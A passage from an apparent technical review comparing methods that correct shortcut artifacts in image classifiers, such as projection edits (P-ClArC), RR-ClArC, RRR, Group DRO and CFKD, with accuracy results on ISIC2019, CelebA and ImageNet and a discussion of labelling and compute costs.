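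P-ClArC's results varied widely. In VGG16, it matched or nearly matched RR-ClArC for brightness and timestamps, without training after the edit. But it lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 65 points in four of the twelve tests, and it lowered artifact accuracy in four, though the average change in artifact accuracy was a gain of 3.1 points. RR-ClArC raised artifact accuracy in every test, by 18.7 points on average, and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 5.5 points.

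An edit can lower accuracy by removing valid evidence or by leaving activations that the upper network can't use. The second cause seems to explain most of the worst failure, P-ClArC's fall to 19.7% accuracy with EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC2019. RR-ClArC worked from the same activations, because the earlier layers were frozen, and reduced the average sensitivity to v by about 98%. The corrected network hardly used v but still classified 78.7% of clean images correctly, so the activations must have contained enough evidence outside v. Fine-tuning the upper network, as Delzer and Bender did, should therefore avoid much of the damage.

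One of the failures would not have shown up in heatmaps. For VGG16 on CelebA, P-ClArC cut the share of relevance on the collar from 13.6% to 4.3%, but accuracy on photographs with collars fell by 22 percentage points.

RR-ClArC can also target one class. In the ImageNet experiment, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a fish, but similar features help classifiers recognise a digital clock or a scoreboard. Dreyer and colleagues selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on these classes in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. In ResNet18 it raised accuracy, because the projection strengthens the timestamp component in images where it is below average. RR-ClArC, with the penalty applied only to "tench", left accuracy on the 20 classes about the same.

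### A projection that changed almost nothing

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, tested P-ClArC on ISIC2019 with two artifacts: band-aids cut out of other images and the inserted text "Clever Hans". They compared it with methods that fine-tuned the last fully connected layers for ten epochs, including A-ClArC and RRR ("right for the right reasons"). During fine-tuning, A-ClArC sets the artifact component of every image to its average over artifact samples, so that the component no longer helps to tell the classes apart. RRR penalises the network's sensitivity to pixels inside a mask of the artifact. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on images with a band-aid, then on images with the text.

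| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.5 / 19.1 | 73.0 / 19.1 | 73.1 / 21.0 | 74.4 / 32.4 |
| ResNet18 | 76.8 / 35.6 | 75.9 / 34.4 | 76.2 / 45.3 | 77.1 / 75.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1 / 30.2 | 80.4 / 29.8 | 80.1 / 79.4 | 80.1 / 65.9 |

P-ClArC never changed artifact accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and it had equally little effect on the original test images. A likely reason is that Pahde and colleagues used a filter as the direction, and projecting out a poorly aligned direction can leave both the artifact and the valid features nearly intact. The pattern CAVs in the RR-ClArC experiments had much larger effects, both good and bad, but the artifacts also differed.

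No method helped much with the band-aids. Some of the pasted band-aids may have covered part of the lesion, and no correction could restore that evidence. For the text in VGG16, even RRR reached only 32.4%, and Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network would have to change more than its last layers to learn a different strategy.

Training can also correct several artifacts in turn. Pahde and colleagues used RRR on VGG16 to remove skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers, and kept the earlier penalties active so that the network wouldn't relearn an old shortcut. Accuracy rose modestly, from 68.7% to 71.8% on images with rulers and from 71.5% to 74.5% on images with band-aids. Accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.2 points, whereas projecting out several directions can remove a large share of the valid signal.

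The medical test results in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* fall between those of these two studies. P-ClArC raised artifact accuracy by 21 to 33 points in the two convolutional networks and lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 43 points. In the vision transformer, it barely changed either accuracy.

### Labels, data and computing time

Of these methods, Group DRO needs the most artifact labels. RRR needs a mask for each artifact, and the mask provides little information if the artifact covers the whole image. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need only enough labelled images from one class to estimate v.

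A first estimate of v can speed up this labelling. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* starts with a few known artifact samples and ranks the remaining images by vᵀa, the component of their activations along v. A person checks the top-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the method then fits a new v to the larger set. This could help P-ClArC and RR-ClArC equally.

CFKD needs no artifact labels, but it needs a teacher to judge altered images. For tissue samples, a human teacher would have to be a pathologist. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each of their 1,000 training and validation images, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000.

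The available data can rule out some methods. DFR and Group DRO can't handle an empty group, such as malignant lesions with band-aids. RR-ClArC can, so the edit is not the only option in that case. CFKD works even if every image in one class has the artifact and none in the other does. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can't estimate v in that case, because neither class has images both with and without the artifact. The training-free projection has a clear advantage when someone has the model and some example images but no suitable training set.

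Projection followed by fine-tuning takes the least computing time. Delzer and Bender calculated pattern CAVs in seconds, and their fine-tuning after the projection usually took one or two minutes. Group DRO often ran for several hundred epochs, though never for more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 epochs, each lasting 10% to 100% longer than an ordinary epoch. CFKD took the most computation because it has to train an image generator and then produce the altered images.

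Searching for good settings can cancel out much of this advantage. Delzer and Bender considered 13 positions for the projection, two classes to supply the examples, two types of CAV and three ways of pooling. Trying all 156 combinations at one to two minutes each would take about three to five hours. Without fine-tuning, each trial would need only forward passes, so a broad search would still take little compute. It would, however, need enough validation images to distinguish good settings from those that scored well by chance.

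Anyone who keeps a copy of the old weights can undo fine-tuning too, so reversibility is only a small advantage of the edits. A more useful difference is that a projection can be switched on or off for each input, as in R-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender didn't test. Doing the same with a fine-tuned network means storing both versions of the layers that changed. If only the last few layers changed, as with RR-ClArC at the last convolutional layer, this takes little extra memory or computation, so a trained correction could also be applied only to images in which a detector finds the artifact.
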